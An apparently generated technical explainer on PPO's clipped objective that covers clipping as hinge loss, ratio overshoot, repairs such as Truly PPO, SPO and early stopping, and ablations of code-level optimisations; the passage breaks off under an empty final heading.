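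At r = 1 a sample contributes A to the objective, and changing the policy can raise that contribution by at most ε|A|, which is 0.4 for the first action in the table and 0.2 for the second. The contribution can fall by more than this. For a good action it can fall by at most A, since the ratio cannot go below zero, but for a bad action it can fall much further. If a bad action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the ratio is 100. With an advantage of −1, the sample's weight in the gradient is then a hundred times what it was at the start.

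Samples with a negative advantage and a large probability ratio push the policy in the right direction, provided that the advantage has the right sign, but a few of them can dominate a minibatch. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) met this problem in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a program to play the battle game Honor of Kings. Their samples came from many earlier policies, so very large ratios were a real danger. Their remedy, dual-clip PPO, puts a floor of cA under a sample's objective when its advantage A is negative, where c is a constant above 1. With c = 3, a sample with an advantage of −1 never contributes less than −3. However, its gradient vanishes once the ratio passes 3, so the sample no longer pushes down the probability of a bad action that has become more than three times as likely.

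Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, go further and clip the ratio on both sides for both signs of the advantage. This requires dropping the outer minimum, which would always select the unclipped loss again. Both middle rows of the table then have zero slope. In tests on competition mathematics with a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, their version averaged 20.7% against 17.5% for GRPO. They trace the main weakness of GRPO's clipping to bad actions whose probability rises. The corrective gradients that the minimum preserves are therefore not always worth keeping, at least when advantage estimates are as crude as GRPO's.

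### When clipping begins to act

Every ratio starts at 1, so clipping cannot affect the first gradient step of an iteration. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) recommends checking the ratios at this point for bugs. If any ratio in the first minibatch differs from 1, the program has not reproduced the probabilities it used during the rollout.

By the second minibatch the policy has changed slightly, but clipping may still have no effect. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves that a sample's gradient equals that of the plain surrogate until its probability ratio reaches the upper clipping limit, if its advantage is positive, or the lower limit, if its advantage is negative. PPO with only one gradient step per batch would therefore never clip anything. According to the same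 paper, steps on reused data may be biased estimates of the policy gradient even when no sample has passed its limit.

When a ratio passes the edge of the clipping range, its sample stops pushing it outwards, but other samples can still move it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the incentive in the surrogate, not the ratio itself or the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is less exact, describing the minimum as ensuring that an update moves the ratio at most ε away from 1.

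### Clipping as classification

A little algebra turns the clipped objective into a standard loss function for sorting examples into two classes. Let y be the sign of the advantage, +1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one, so that A = y|A|. Then

$$\min\big(rA,\ A+\epsilon|A|\big) = A + |A|\min\big(y(r-1),\ \epsilon\big) = \underbrace{A+\epsilon|A|}_{\text{fixed}} - |A|\max\big(0,\ \epsilon - y(r-1)\big)$$

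The first part of the last expression does not depend on the policy's parameters. Maximising the clipped objective is therefore the same as minimising the average of

$$|A|\,\max\big(0,\ \epsilon - y(r-1)\big).$$

This is a weighted version of the hinge loss, which is best known from support vector machines. These classifiers give each example a score whose sign is the predicted label. The hinge loss is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least a chosen margin, and otherwise it is proportional to the shortfall. In PPO, the label is the sign of the advantage, the score is r − 1, the margin is ε, and the weight is the size of the advantage. In the second row of the table, for example, the loss is 2 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.4, which is the gap between the ceiling of 2.4 and the value of 1.0.

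*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same form by adding the constant directly to PPO's loss. Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) start from this form in their convergence proof in *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*.

The identity implies that ε works as a target for each sample within the objective, whereas OpenAI's documentation describes it as roughly how far the new policy may go from the old. The margin in a hinge loss is a minimum, so with ε = 0.2 the loss reaches zero only when every good action in the batch has gained at least 20% of its old probability and every bad one has lost at least 20%. Going further in the same direction does not increase the loss.

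Treating the advantages as labels may seem to throw information away, but Huang and colleagues start from a lemma in which the signs alone are enough. If a new policy raises the probability only of actions with non-negative advantages, and lowers it only for those with non-positive ones, then it is at least as good as the old policy from every state. The lemma follows from the performance difference identity. The old policy's advantages average to zero in each state, so the new policy's expected advantage is

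$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a\mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\big)\,A(s,a).$$

Every term in this sum is at least zero, so the new policy cannot be worse.

Unlike TRPO's bound, this argument puts no limit on how far the policy moves. But it requires the probability of every action to change in the correct direction in every state, including those absent from the batch. A network is unlikely to meet that condition because each update changes all its outputs at once. The lemma explains why moving probabilities in the direction of the labels is a sensible aim, but not why a PPO update should succeed.

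In *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) argue that a good critic gets the sign of the advantage wrong mainly when the true advantage is close to zero. These samples have little weight, so their wrong labels do little harm. Huang and colleagues offer this as a reason for PPO's robustness.

The argument is plausible for errors in the critic's forecasts but weaker for luck in the rollout. PPO weights each sample by its *estimated* advantage, and a good action followed by bad luck can get a large negative estimate. The problem is extreme in GRPO. Liu and Chen give an example of two answers that share their first eight tokens and differ only in the last one. Only one answer is right, so the shared tokens get a positive label in that answer and a negative label in the other, each with the full weight of its answer.

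The classification view also suggests variants, since r − 1 is only one possible score. Suppose a good action has an old probability of 0.01 and the margin is 0.2. If the score is the difference in probabilities, π − π_old, the objective rewards raising the action's probability until it reaches 0.21. With the ratio, that incentive ends at 0.012. Huang and colleagues ran PPO with ordinary gradient steps using three other scores: this difference, the logarithm of the ratio, and the square root of the ratio minus 1. On a small version of the game Breakout, with five seeds each, the difference averaged 17.1, the logarithm 12.2 and the square root 18.1. Standard PPO averaged 21.5 with a standard deviation of 19.4, a spread too wide to rank the scores. Schulman and colleagues had also tried clipping the logarithm of the ratio in 2017 and found it no better, so these results give little sign that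 the ratio is a uniquely good choice.

### Which policies maximise the objective?

If each advantage is a fixed number, the clipped objective reaches its ceiling for a good action at every ratio from 1 + ε upwards, and for a bad action at every ratio from 1 − ε down to zero.

Suppose that in some state the old policy takes a common action with probability 0.9 and a rare action with probability 0.1. Their advantages are −1 and 9, which average to zero under the old policy, as exact advantages must. The objective is highest when the common action's ratio is at most 0.8 and the rare action's is at least 1.2. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, both conditions hold whenever the rare action's probability is at least 0.28. A policy that raises this probability to 0.28 therefore scores the same as one that always takes the rare action.

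Liu lists several things that still favour smaller policy changes. Each iteration starts at r = 1 and moves by gradient steps, and because the samples share a network, an update for one can also change the ratios of others. Experiments would have to show whether these effects keep real runs inside the clipping range. Liu's mathematical analysis covers two other effects, noise in the advantages and an explicit penalty.

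Suppose that the same action in the same state has an estimated advantage of 3 half the time and −1 the other half, because of luck later in the rollout. When the ratio r exceeds 1.2, clipping holds the contribution of the positive samples constant, while the negative samples still push the ratio down. The expected objective therefore rises with a slope of 1 inside the clipping range, peaks at 1.2 when r = 1.2, and then falls with a slope of −0.5, reaching 1.05 at r = 1.5. Here, the lack of a floor on the negative samples' contribution restrains increases in the ratio, because their losses count in full while the positive samples' gains are capped.

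In general, let Ā be the action's average advantage, and let A⁺ and A⁻ be the averages of the advantage's positive and negative parts, here 1.5 and −0.5. The slope of the expected objective is A⁺ below the clipping range, Ā inside it and A⁻ above it. If both signs occur, the best ratio is 1 + ε when Ā is positive and 1 − ε when it is negative. The size of Ā doesn't affect the best ratio, so an average advantage of 0.001 gives the same ratio as one of 10.

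When the average advantage Ā is exactly zero, the expected objective is flat inside the range and falls as the ratio moves outside it in either direction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) finds this shape in language-model training when the automatic grader is wrong half the time. It adds that replacing the noisy advantages with their average is generally invalid. In this example the average is zero, so the replacement would make the objective flat everywhere and hide the drop outside the range.

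These results describe an average over many draws of the noise. In continuous control, a batch rarely contains the same state and action twice, so each pair has only one advantage estimate, with one sign, and the optimum for that batch can again lie anywhere beyond the edge of the clipping range. Noise can limit the policy's movement only to the extent that the network treats similar samples alike. GRPO comes closer to Liu's setting when several answers in a group begin with the same tokens.

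An explicit penalty restrains the policy more directly. Liu adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, the reverse of the direction used in the 2017 penalty. For a single ratio, ignoring the condition that probabilities sum to one, the optimum is exp(Ā/β) clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the intuition that PPO clips the best ratio is correct in this case.

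Probabilities do have to sum to one, however, and this can force some ratios outside the range. The optimum over all policies is then

$$r^* = \text{clip}\Big(e^{(\bar A - z)/\beta},\ \min\big(1-\epsilon,\ e^{(A^+ - z)/\beta}\big),\ \max\big(1+\epsilon,\ e^{(A^- - z)/\beta}\big)\Big),$$

where z is a number for each state that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first argument is an exponential weighting, which multiplies the old probability of each action by a factor that grows with its advantage. The other two are the limits, and they can widen beyond 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Liu calls this "leaky" clipping.

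In the two-action example with β = 1, the optimum has ratios of about 0.85 for the common action and 2.32 for the rare one, so the rare action's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.23. The rare action's own sample stops rewarding an increase once that probability reaches 0.12. The rest of the rise occurs because the objective still rewards lowering the common action's probability, and with only two actions, the rare action gains whatever the common one loses. Clipping still limits the rise considerably, since with the same penalty and no clipping, the rare action's probability would exceed 0.999.

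Liu's formula gives the best policy when the optimiser can freely set the probabilities in each state. PPO takes a limited number of steps with a shared network, so the formula gives the policy those steps would approach if nothing else interfered, which they may not reach. The formula also assumes a penalty for moving away from the old policy, whereas language-model training usually penalises distance from a fixed reference policy.

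### Why adding a constant changes the answer

Liu also points out that adding the same constant to the advantages of all actions in a state generally changes the optimal policy. The table shows this for the two-action example, still with β = 1 and ε = 0.2.

| Constant added | Advantage of common action | Advantage of rare action | Best probability of rare action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −11 | −1 | 0.28 |
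| 0 | −1 | 9 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 0.12 |

The rare action is better than the common one by 10 in every row, and only this difference matters when choosing between them. With the constant 2, both advantages are positive. The objective now rewards raising the common action's probability, which holds the rare action at the edge of its range. With the constant −10, both advantages are negative, and the common action loses probability until it reaches the lower edge of its range.

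Most policy-gradient methods do not behave this way. Adding a constant k to the advantages in the plain surrogate changes its value in a state to

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[r\,(A+k)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[rA\big] + k,$$

because the average of r over the old policy's actions is the sum of the new policy's probabilities, which is 1. The extra k is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays where it was. The same fact permits the use of advantages in place of Q.

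Clipping breaks this rule because the ceiling, A + ε|A|, depends on the sign of A. In classification terms, a different constant changes the labels. The first step of an iteration is unaffected, since no ratio has reached an edge of the clipping range, but after that the choice of baseline can change where the policy moves as well as how noisy the updates are. If a critic's forecast for a state is 2 points too low, every advantage there is 2 points too high, as in the last row of the table.

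In Liu's illustration, the advantages have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The ordinary limits hold for one set of average advantages, but adding 0.2 to all of them, or subtracting it, is enough to widen the limits for some actions.

Standard implementations deliberately make such a shift by subtracting the mean advantage of each minibatch, then dividing by the standard deviation, as a guide on the ICLR Blog Track describes. The shift is the same for all states in the minibatch, but it depends on which other samples the shuffle put there. A sample with a small positive advantage can therefore get a positive label in one epoch and a negative one in the next. The practical effect may be modest, since only samples near the mean change sign and their weights are small. Andrychowicz and colleagues, whom the guide cites, found in 2021 experiments on simulated robots that normalising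 advantages this way made little difference to performance.

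## Does clipping keep the new policy close to the old one?

Clipping restrains the policy but does not reliably keep it close to the old one. It removes the incentive to push a sample's ratio further out, which is all that Schulman and colleagues claimed for it, but it does not pull the ratio back. Whether the ratio stays inside the clip range depends on the step size, the optimiser and the other samples.

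### How a ratio leaves the range

A single gradient step can move the probability ratio past the clipping limit. In a simple example, a policy has two actions and one adjustable number z, the logit of the first action, which sets that action's probability to 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 0 the probability is 0.5. The batch holds one sample, in which the first action has an advantage of 1. The objective's slope in z is 0.5, so a gradient step of size 2 moves z from 0 to 1. The probability rises to 0.731 and its ratio to the old probability rises to 1.46, well past the limit of 1.2 for ε = 0.2.

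Clipping cannot prevent this, because the ratio is still 1 when the program computes the step. At the next step the gradient is zero, so the ratio stays at 1.46 for the remaining epochs.

Smaller steps overshoot less. With a step size of 0.1, the ratio crosses the limit on the ninth step and stops at about 1.22. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* states more generally that clipping keeps the average total variation distance within roughly ε/2, but only if the learning rate is small enough.

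Momentum can keep moving a ratio after its gradient becomes zero. PPO implementations usually use Adam, an optimiser that carries over part of its earlier steps. In the example, simple momentum with the common coefficient of 0.9 would move z by another 0.9 even with a zero gradient, bringing the ratio to 1.74.

Other samples can also push a clipped sample's ratio further past the limit, even when every step is tiny. Suppose the same action is good in two states, and a shared parameter θ sets its logit to θ in the first state and θ/2 in the second. The first ratio reaches 1.2 at θ = 0.41, and its sample stops contributing to the gradient. The second ratio is then only 1.10, so the second sample keeps raising θ until it reaches 0.81, where the first ratio is 1.38.

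Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, gave the general condition for this. Let $g$ be the gradient of the whole clipped objective, and let sample $t$ have a ratio beyond the edge that its advantage favours. If

$$A_t\; g \cdot \nabla r_t > 0,$$

then any sufficiently small step along $g$ moves $r_t$ even further from 1. The proof is the chain rule, since $g \cdot \nabla r_t$ is the rate at which the ratio changes along the step. Sample $t$ contributes nothing to $g$, so the push comes entirely from the other samples.

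Across a million samples from benchmark tasks, the condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. The paper does not make clear whether these are percentages of all samples or only of clipped ones. If they refer to clipped samples, the rest of the batch pulled their ratios back more often than it pushed them out.

### When the sampled ratios are in range but the policies are not close

In continuous control, a batch usually contains only one action from each state, and the clipped objective has no term for the other actions. Suppose the old policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three actions, and the batch contains only the first. If the new policy assigns 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, the ratio for the sampled action is still 1, but the KL divergence from old to new is 0.64. The divergence grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero.

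Wang and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever there are at least three actions, or when the policy draws continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution. In the Gaussian case, the new policy can become much narrower while its mean shifts enough to keep the sampled action's density unchanged. For example, if the old policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sampled action is 1, a new policy with mean 0.763 and standard deviation 0.1 gives that action the same density, but the KL divergence is about 76.

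In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that this theorem describes an extreme case with a single sample, whereas PPO trains on batches. The objection is fair, because similar states in the batch will often supply the missing actions, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training finds such a policy. The result also depends on the measure of distance between policies. In the three-action example, the total variation distance never exceeds 0.25, however small the third probability becomes.

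Keeping *every* action's ratio within the clip range would be a much stronger condition than limiting the divergence between the two policies. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that a limit on the ratios implies a limit on divergence, but not the reverse. A Gaussian policy can keep every ratio within the clip range only if it stays unchanged, because any change in its mean or spread moves the ratios for some actions far from the mean out of that range.

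### What happens in training

Wang and colleagues trained PPO with ε = 0.2 on six simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds each, and compared the old and new policies after each iteration's updates. On Hopper, Reacher (a jointed arm) and Walker2d (a two-legged robot), more than 30% of the sampled ratios were outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. The largest ratio exceeded 4 on every task.

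The same experiments give the clearest evidence that clipping does restrain the policy. When Wang and colleagues widened the clip range to 0.6 or removed clipping, the largest ratios and KL divergences increased greatly, and training failed on all the tasks.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared standard PPO, PPO without the usual code-level optimisations, and TRPO on Humanoid, a simulated human figure. They used a search to choose the settings for each method. Every 25 iterations, they recorded the largest ratio and the KL divergence between successive policies.

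All three algorithms consistently broke the ratio limit. This is unsurprising for TRPO, which does not limit individual ratios. But the average KL divergence in both versions of PPO stayed small relative to TRPO's limit of 0.07. Results were similar on held-out rollouts, so the low average was not specific to the training samples.

Although both versions of PPO used the same clipped objective, the average KL divergence tended to rise throughout training in the stripped-down version, while in standard PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Learning-rate decay, one of the optimisations in standard PPO, could cause such a fall, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that how far a policy moves depends heavily on how the optimiser maximises the objective.

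Sun and colleagues varied the clip range and the learning-rate schedule on Ant, a four-legged robot. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, clipping did not keep the ratios between 0.5 and 2. Reducing the rate linearly to zero helped, but some ratios still left that interval. At ε = 0.1, the clip range with the best reward, the largest ratio was about 4.48 and the smallest about 0.007, so one sampled action had become roughly 150 times less likely. Adding epochs spread the ratios further when the clip range and schedule stayed the same.

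These extremes look alarming, but they are a poor guide to the distance between policies. Suppose an update shifts the mean of a Gaussian policy by $d$ standard deviations in every state and leaves its spread alone. The KL divergence is $d^2/2$. If a sampled action lies $x$ standard deviations from the old mean, in the direction of the shift, its ratio is

$$r = \exp\!\big(d\,x - d^2/2\big).$$

With $d$ = 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.02, which is ordinary for a PPO update. About 31% of sampled ratios fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, and the largest in a batch of 2,048 is typically about 1.9. At a KL divergence of 0.07, the largest ratio in a batch that size is typically 3.3. So Engstrom and colleagues' two findings, that ratios went outside their limits and that the average KL divergence was small, are compatible.

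### Repairs that pull the ratio back

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that the gradient of the clipped objective equals that of a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero while the sample still contributes to the gradient and, once clipping applies, exactly large enough to cancel the sample's gradient. This is a penalty only in a loose sense, since it never pushes the ratio back. Still, describing clipping this way helps to compare the proposed repairs, and it suggests the obvious change of making the correction stronger.

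The table shows several objectives applied to the two-action example after its first step, when the ratio is 1.46. The next step again has size 2.

| Objective | Slope in r at r = 1.46 | Ratio after the next step |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 1 | 1.71 |
| Clipping | 0 | 1.46 |
| Rollback, strength 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.36 |
| Quadratic penalty | −1.31 | 0.98 |

Wang and colleagues proposed rollback, which reverses the slope of the objective where clipping would make it zero. If the reversal's strength grows without limit, the policy that maximises the objective has every ratio inside the clipping range. With a finite strength, rollback only counteracts the push from other samples.

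The second change in "Truly Proximal Policy Optimization" addresses cases where the KL divergence is large even though the probability ratio is within the clipping range. It removes a sample's gradient when the KL divergence in that state exceeds a limit and the sample's term in the objective is already higher than it was under the old policy. The full method, Truly PPO, applies a KL penalty under those conditions instead of removing the gradient. The table gives the average reward over the last 40% of training episodes.

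| Task | PPO | PPO with rollback | KL-triggered clipping | Truly PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,344 | 6,511 | 6,857 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 116 | 99 | 94 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,600 | 4,618 | 5,047 | 5,159 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,014 | 2,963 | 3,264 |
| Walker2d | 3,276 | 3,850 | 3,635 | 4,085 |

Truly PPO beat PPO on five of the six tasks, by 25% on Walker2d and 15% on Hopper. It reached a reward of 3,000 on Walker2d in about 244,000 steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO. But staying closer to the old policy cannot fully explain these gains. On some tasks, Truly PPO's largest KL divergences were slightly higher than those of KL-triggered clipping alone, yet it matched or beat that method on every task except Swimmer.

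Truly PPO has an improvement theorem, but the theorem covers a different version of the algorithm from the one tested. It assumes an exact maximiser, the largest KL divergence over all states, and a penalty coefficient that, at γ = 0.99, is 39,600 times the largest absolute advantage. The experiments used a coefficient of 5 and the KL divergence in each sampled state. TRPO has the same kind of gap between its theorem and the algorithm used in practice.

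A quadratic penalty removes the hard edge altogether. Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, maximises the average of

$$rA - \frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(r-1)^2.$$

For a single sample, this expression is highest at r = 1 + ε if the advantage is positive and at r = 1 − ε if it is negative. These are also PPO's clipping limits, but SPO moves the ratio towards them from either side. SPO still depends on a suitable step size. In the two-action example, the ratio swings between about 0.98 and 1.48 with steps of size 2, but settles at 1.2 with steps of size 1.

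Xie and colleagues tested SPO against PPO on six simulated control tasks with policy networks of three and seven layers, keeping all other settings the same. They recorded the largest batch average of |r − 1| during training. With three layers, PPO's value was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks but reached 2,547 and 3,690 on the other two. With seven layers, it exceeded 100 on every task. SPO's value stayed below 0.2 on every task at both depths.

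The true average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions is twice the total variation distance between the two policies, so it cannot exceed 2. Sample averages in the thousands therefore do not measure how far the policy moved in general. They are a sign of serious trouble, because they mean that the new policy gave some recorded actions a far higher density than the old policy did.

SPO scored higher than PPO on all six tasks with seven-layer networks, but on only three with three-layer networks. Those three included both tasks on which PPO's ratios had exploded. PPO usually did better than SPO on the tasks where its average deviation stayed moderate. The penalty therefore seems to help mainly by preventing breakdowns. Xie and colleagues did not retune PPO for the deeper networks, so a lower learning rate might also have prevented some of these breakdowns.

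The quadratic penalty can also correct too strongly. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, point out that its correction has no upper limit for rare actions. If a good action's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, its ratio is 100. At ε = 0.2, SPO then multiplies the sample's ordinary gradient by about −494, although the probability has risen by less than 0.001. Their alternative for language models penalises the absolute change in probability. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless applies SPO to language models, and *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to plan control actions.

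### Stopping before the policy moves too far

Clipping can still leave the new policy too far from the old one. A program can limit this without changing the objective, by monitoring the policy and ending the epochs early. OpenAI's teaching code does this when the average KL divergence between the two policies passes a threshold.

Sun and colleagues dropped clipping altogether. Their algorithm, Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), maximises the plain surrogate objective and computes the average of |r − 1| after each epoch. If the average exceeds 0.25, it stops and collects new data. This threshold corresponds to an estimated total variation distance of 0.125, slightly more than the 0.1 that clipping at ε = 0.2 would allow if it kept every ratio within its range.

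ESPO clearly outperformed PPO and TRPO on Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and a humanoid stand-up task, with five seeds per task. The comparison was reasonably fair to PPO, since Sun and colleagues tried many clip ranges for it and decayed its learning rate. Adding KL-based stopping to PPO also raised its reward considerably on four tasks and kept its ratios within bounds. On Ant, though, PPO with ten parallel workers beat ESPO with one and did about as well as ESPO with ten.

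The experiments also show that stopping rules with similar extreme ratios can differ in average deviation. A KL threshold of 0.05 and an average-deviation threshold of 0.25 produced similar ranges of ratios, but the average deviation was much smaller under the KL rule. ESPO still learned better with the looser deviation rule, so keeping the new policy closer to the old one was not always an advantage.

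Early stopping cannot undo a step that has already gone too far. In the two-action example, it would stop after the first step, when the ratio is already 1.46, and keep the new policy. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* instead adapts the learning rate, lowering it when the estimated total variation distance exceeds ε/2 and raising it when the distance is well below that. This addresses the cause of the overshoot, but it only takes effect from the next update.

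### Is a small average KL divergence enough?

Engstrom and colleagues' measurements suggest that breaking PPO's ratio limits may be harmless as long as the average KL divergence stays small. The Gaussian calculation partly supports this by showing that many ratios can fall out of range even when the policy changes only modestly. Xie and colleagues likewise interpret clipping as an attempt to limit the average total variation distance, the quantity in Achiam and colleagues' bound.

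But a small average in a tuned run is weak evidence that clipping produced it. Engstrom and colleagues selected their settings for reward, which tends to rule out learning rates that wreck the policy. When Xie and colleagues deepened the network without retuning, or when Sun and colleagues added epochs, the same clipped objective no longer kept the ratios under control. The small average depends on the whole training set-up, including the learning rate and the number of steps.

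As with TRPO, the average KL divergence can stay small even when the policy changes a lot in rarely visited states. In Wang and colleagues' PPO runs, the maximum KL divergence over sampled states grew during training. It is unclear from these runs whether the changes in the outlying states reduced reward, so the practical size of this theoretical risk is unknown.

A small average KL divergence also does not guarantee that PPO improves the policy. A divergence of 0.07 is far too large for the improvement bounds to guarantee improvement, whether for TRPO or PPO.

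Controlling the average KL divergence directly has had mixed results. Colletti and Holzinger trained PPO-KL with an adaptive penalty that aimed for an average of 0.02. Over five seeds, it did about as well as clipping on most of the seven tasks, but on Ant it scored 159 against clipping's 2,193. The Ant result shows that replacing clipping with a target for the average can fail badly on a task where clipping works. It does not prove that a small average was insufficient, because an adaptive penalty can miss its target.

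## How much of PPO's performance comes from clipping?

Clipping probably contributes less to PPO's performance than the 2017 comparison suggests. In that comparison, removing clipping and changing nothing else cut the average score from 0.82 to −0.39. When Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping and then searched for new settings, PPO earned 13% less reward on one task and showed no clear loss on two others. In the same experiments, they traced most of PPO's lead over TRPO to code-level optimisations, which the 2017 paper barely mentions or leaves out.

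### The nine code-level optimisations

Engstrom and colleagues compared OpenAI's standard implementation of PPO with the published description and listed nine additions.

| Optimisation | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far one iteration moves the critic's forecast for a state |
| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by a running measure of how much rewards vary |
| Initialisation | Starts the networks from orthogonal weight matrices, scaled differently in each layer |
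| Learning-rate annealing | Lowers the learning rate during training, on some tasks |
| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards off at a fixed limit, usually ±5 or ±10 |
| Observation normalisation | Rescales the state variables to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Observation clipping | Cuts the state variables off at a fixed limit, usually ±10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent between network layers |
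| Gradient clipping | Shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds 0.5 |

None of these needs the clipped objective, so engineers can add most of them to TRPO or any other policy-gradient method.

For reward scaling, the program keeps a running sum, multiplying it by γ at each step and adding the new reward. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum over training so far. If a task's rewards were ten times larger, the scaled rewards would be the same. Most implementations also normalise the advantages, which already makes the policy update insensitive to the size of rewards. The scaling therefore probably acts mainly through the critic, which would otherwise have to predict returns in the hundreds on one task and below one on another.

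Value clipping has the same form as the clipped policy objective. The program computes two squared errors, one for the critic's new forecast and one for that forecast clipped to within ε of the old one, and trains on the larger. Suppose the old forecast is 10, the target is 12 and ε is 0.2. Once the new forecast passes 10.2, the clipped error stays at 1.8², or 3.24, and is the larger of the two, so the sample stops moving the forecast towards 12. Here ε is an amount of reward, not a ratio, so its effect depends on whether the program has scaled the rewards. Testing such additions one at a time could therefore be misleading.

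Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test all 16 combinations of the first four optimisations in the table. For each combination, they trained PPO on Humanoid and Walker2d with a range of learning rates and five random seeds, and kept the learning rate with the best average reward. On each task, they compared the 40 agents that had a given optimisation with the 40 that lacked it. Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each had a marked effect, and PPO reached its highest rewards only with all three. Value clipping showed no such benefit. They did not test the other five optimisations, which include observation normalisation.

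### PPO and TRPO with the same additions

The next experiment tested PPO and TRPO with and without the optimisations. Stripped-down PPO kept the clipped objective but used raw rewards, default initial weights, a constant learning rate and an ordinary critic loss. The enhanced TRPO used PPO's optimisations, except that a schedule for its KL limit replaced learning-rate annealing. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each average, and the table gives 95% confidence intervals. The last row is a version of PPO without clipping.

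| Algorithm | Code-level optimisations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Standard set | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO | None | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
| TRPO | None | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 586 (576–596) |
| TRPO | Chosen by search | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 1,030 (979–1,083) |
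| PPO without clipping | Chosen by search | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) | 831 (798–869) |

Standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. The share of that lead due to the optimisations depends on the order of the changes. On Walker2d, adding the optimisations to TRPO gains 259 points, and then switching to PPO gains another 242. Switching to PPO first loses 56 points, and adding the optimisations then gains 557. Even in the order less favourable to them, the optimisations account for 52% of PPO's lead on Walker2d, 79% on Hopper and 60% on Humanoid.

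The choice between PPO and TRPO has no consistent effect. On Humanoid, PPO beats TRPO by 88 points when neither has the optimisations and loses by 224 when both do. Part of that loss may come from tuning, since Engstrom and colleagues searched over the optimisations for TRPO but took PPO's from OpenAI's code.

They summarise the table with two measures. "Average algorithmic improvement" is the larger of the two gaps between PPO and TRPO, with and without the optimisations, and is 242, 99 and 224 for the three tasks. "Average code-level improvement" is the larger of the two gains from adding the optimisations, to PPO or to TRPO, and is 557, 421 and 444. Despite their names, both measures are maxima. The first also uses absolute differences, so the 224 on Humanoid is TRPO's lead over PPO. Averaging instead gives 149, 73 and 156 for the algorithm and 408, 397 and 288 for the optimisations. The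 optimisations still matter more than the algorithm on every task, though by a smaller margin on Humanoid.

### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues removed clipping by setting ε to 10³². They describe the resulting difference from standard PPO as small, which is fair for Hopper and Humanoid, where the confidence intervals overlap. On Walker2d the intervals are well apart, and the clipped version averaged 425 higher. The unclipped version, which kept the code-level optimisations, also had a higher average on all three tasks than PPO with clipping but without those optimisations. The difference was clear on Hopper and Humanoid.

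The settings that the search chose explain much of the conflict with the 2017 result.

| Policy learning rate | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 |
| PPO without clipping | 0.0000725 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |

The unclipped version used a learning rate 5 to 7.5 times smaller. Both versions made ten passes over each batch, so the smaller rate limited how far the unclipped policy could move from the old one. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues had left the learning rate unchanged, so nothing limited how far their unclipped policy could move. Together, the two experiments suggest that a lower learning rate can do much of what clipping does, although performance was somewhat worse on Walker2d.

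The unclipped version also benefited from a search over the code-level settings, while standard PPO had to use OpenAI's. The unclipped version's final settings included a lower λ in its advantage estimates, an entropy term, and a limit on the length of the gradient that standard PPO appears to have run without. However, standard PPO had its own tunable setting, ε, which the unclipped version lacks. Because Engstrom and colleagues tuned every variant separately for each task, the table compares algorithms near their best and does not show how hard those settings were to find.

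The tests were also narrow, using three simulated robots and policy networks with two 64-unit layers. The Humanoid scores were about 800, while Wang and colleagues' PPO runs averaged 6,621 on a version of that task, so the Humanoid columns probably compare policies that had only begun to learn.

### Other objectives under one set of code

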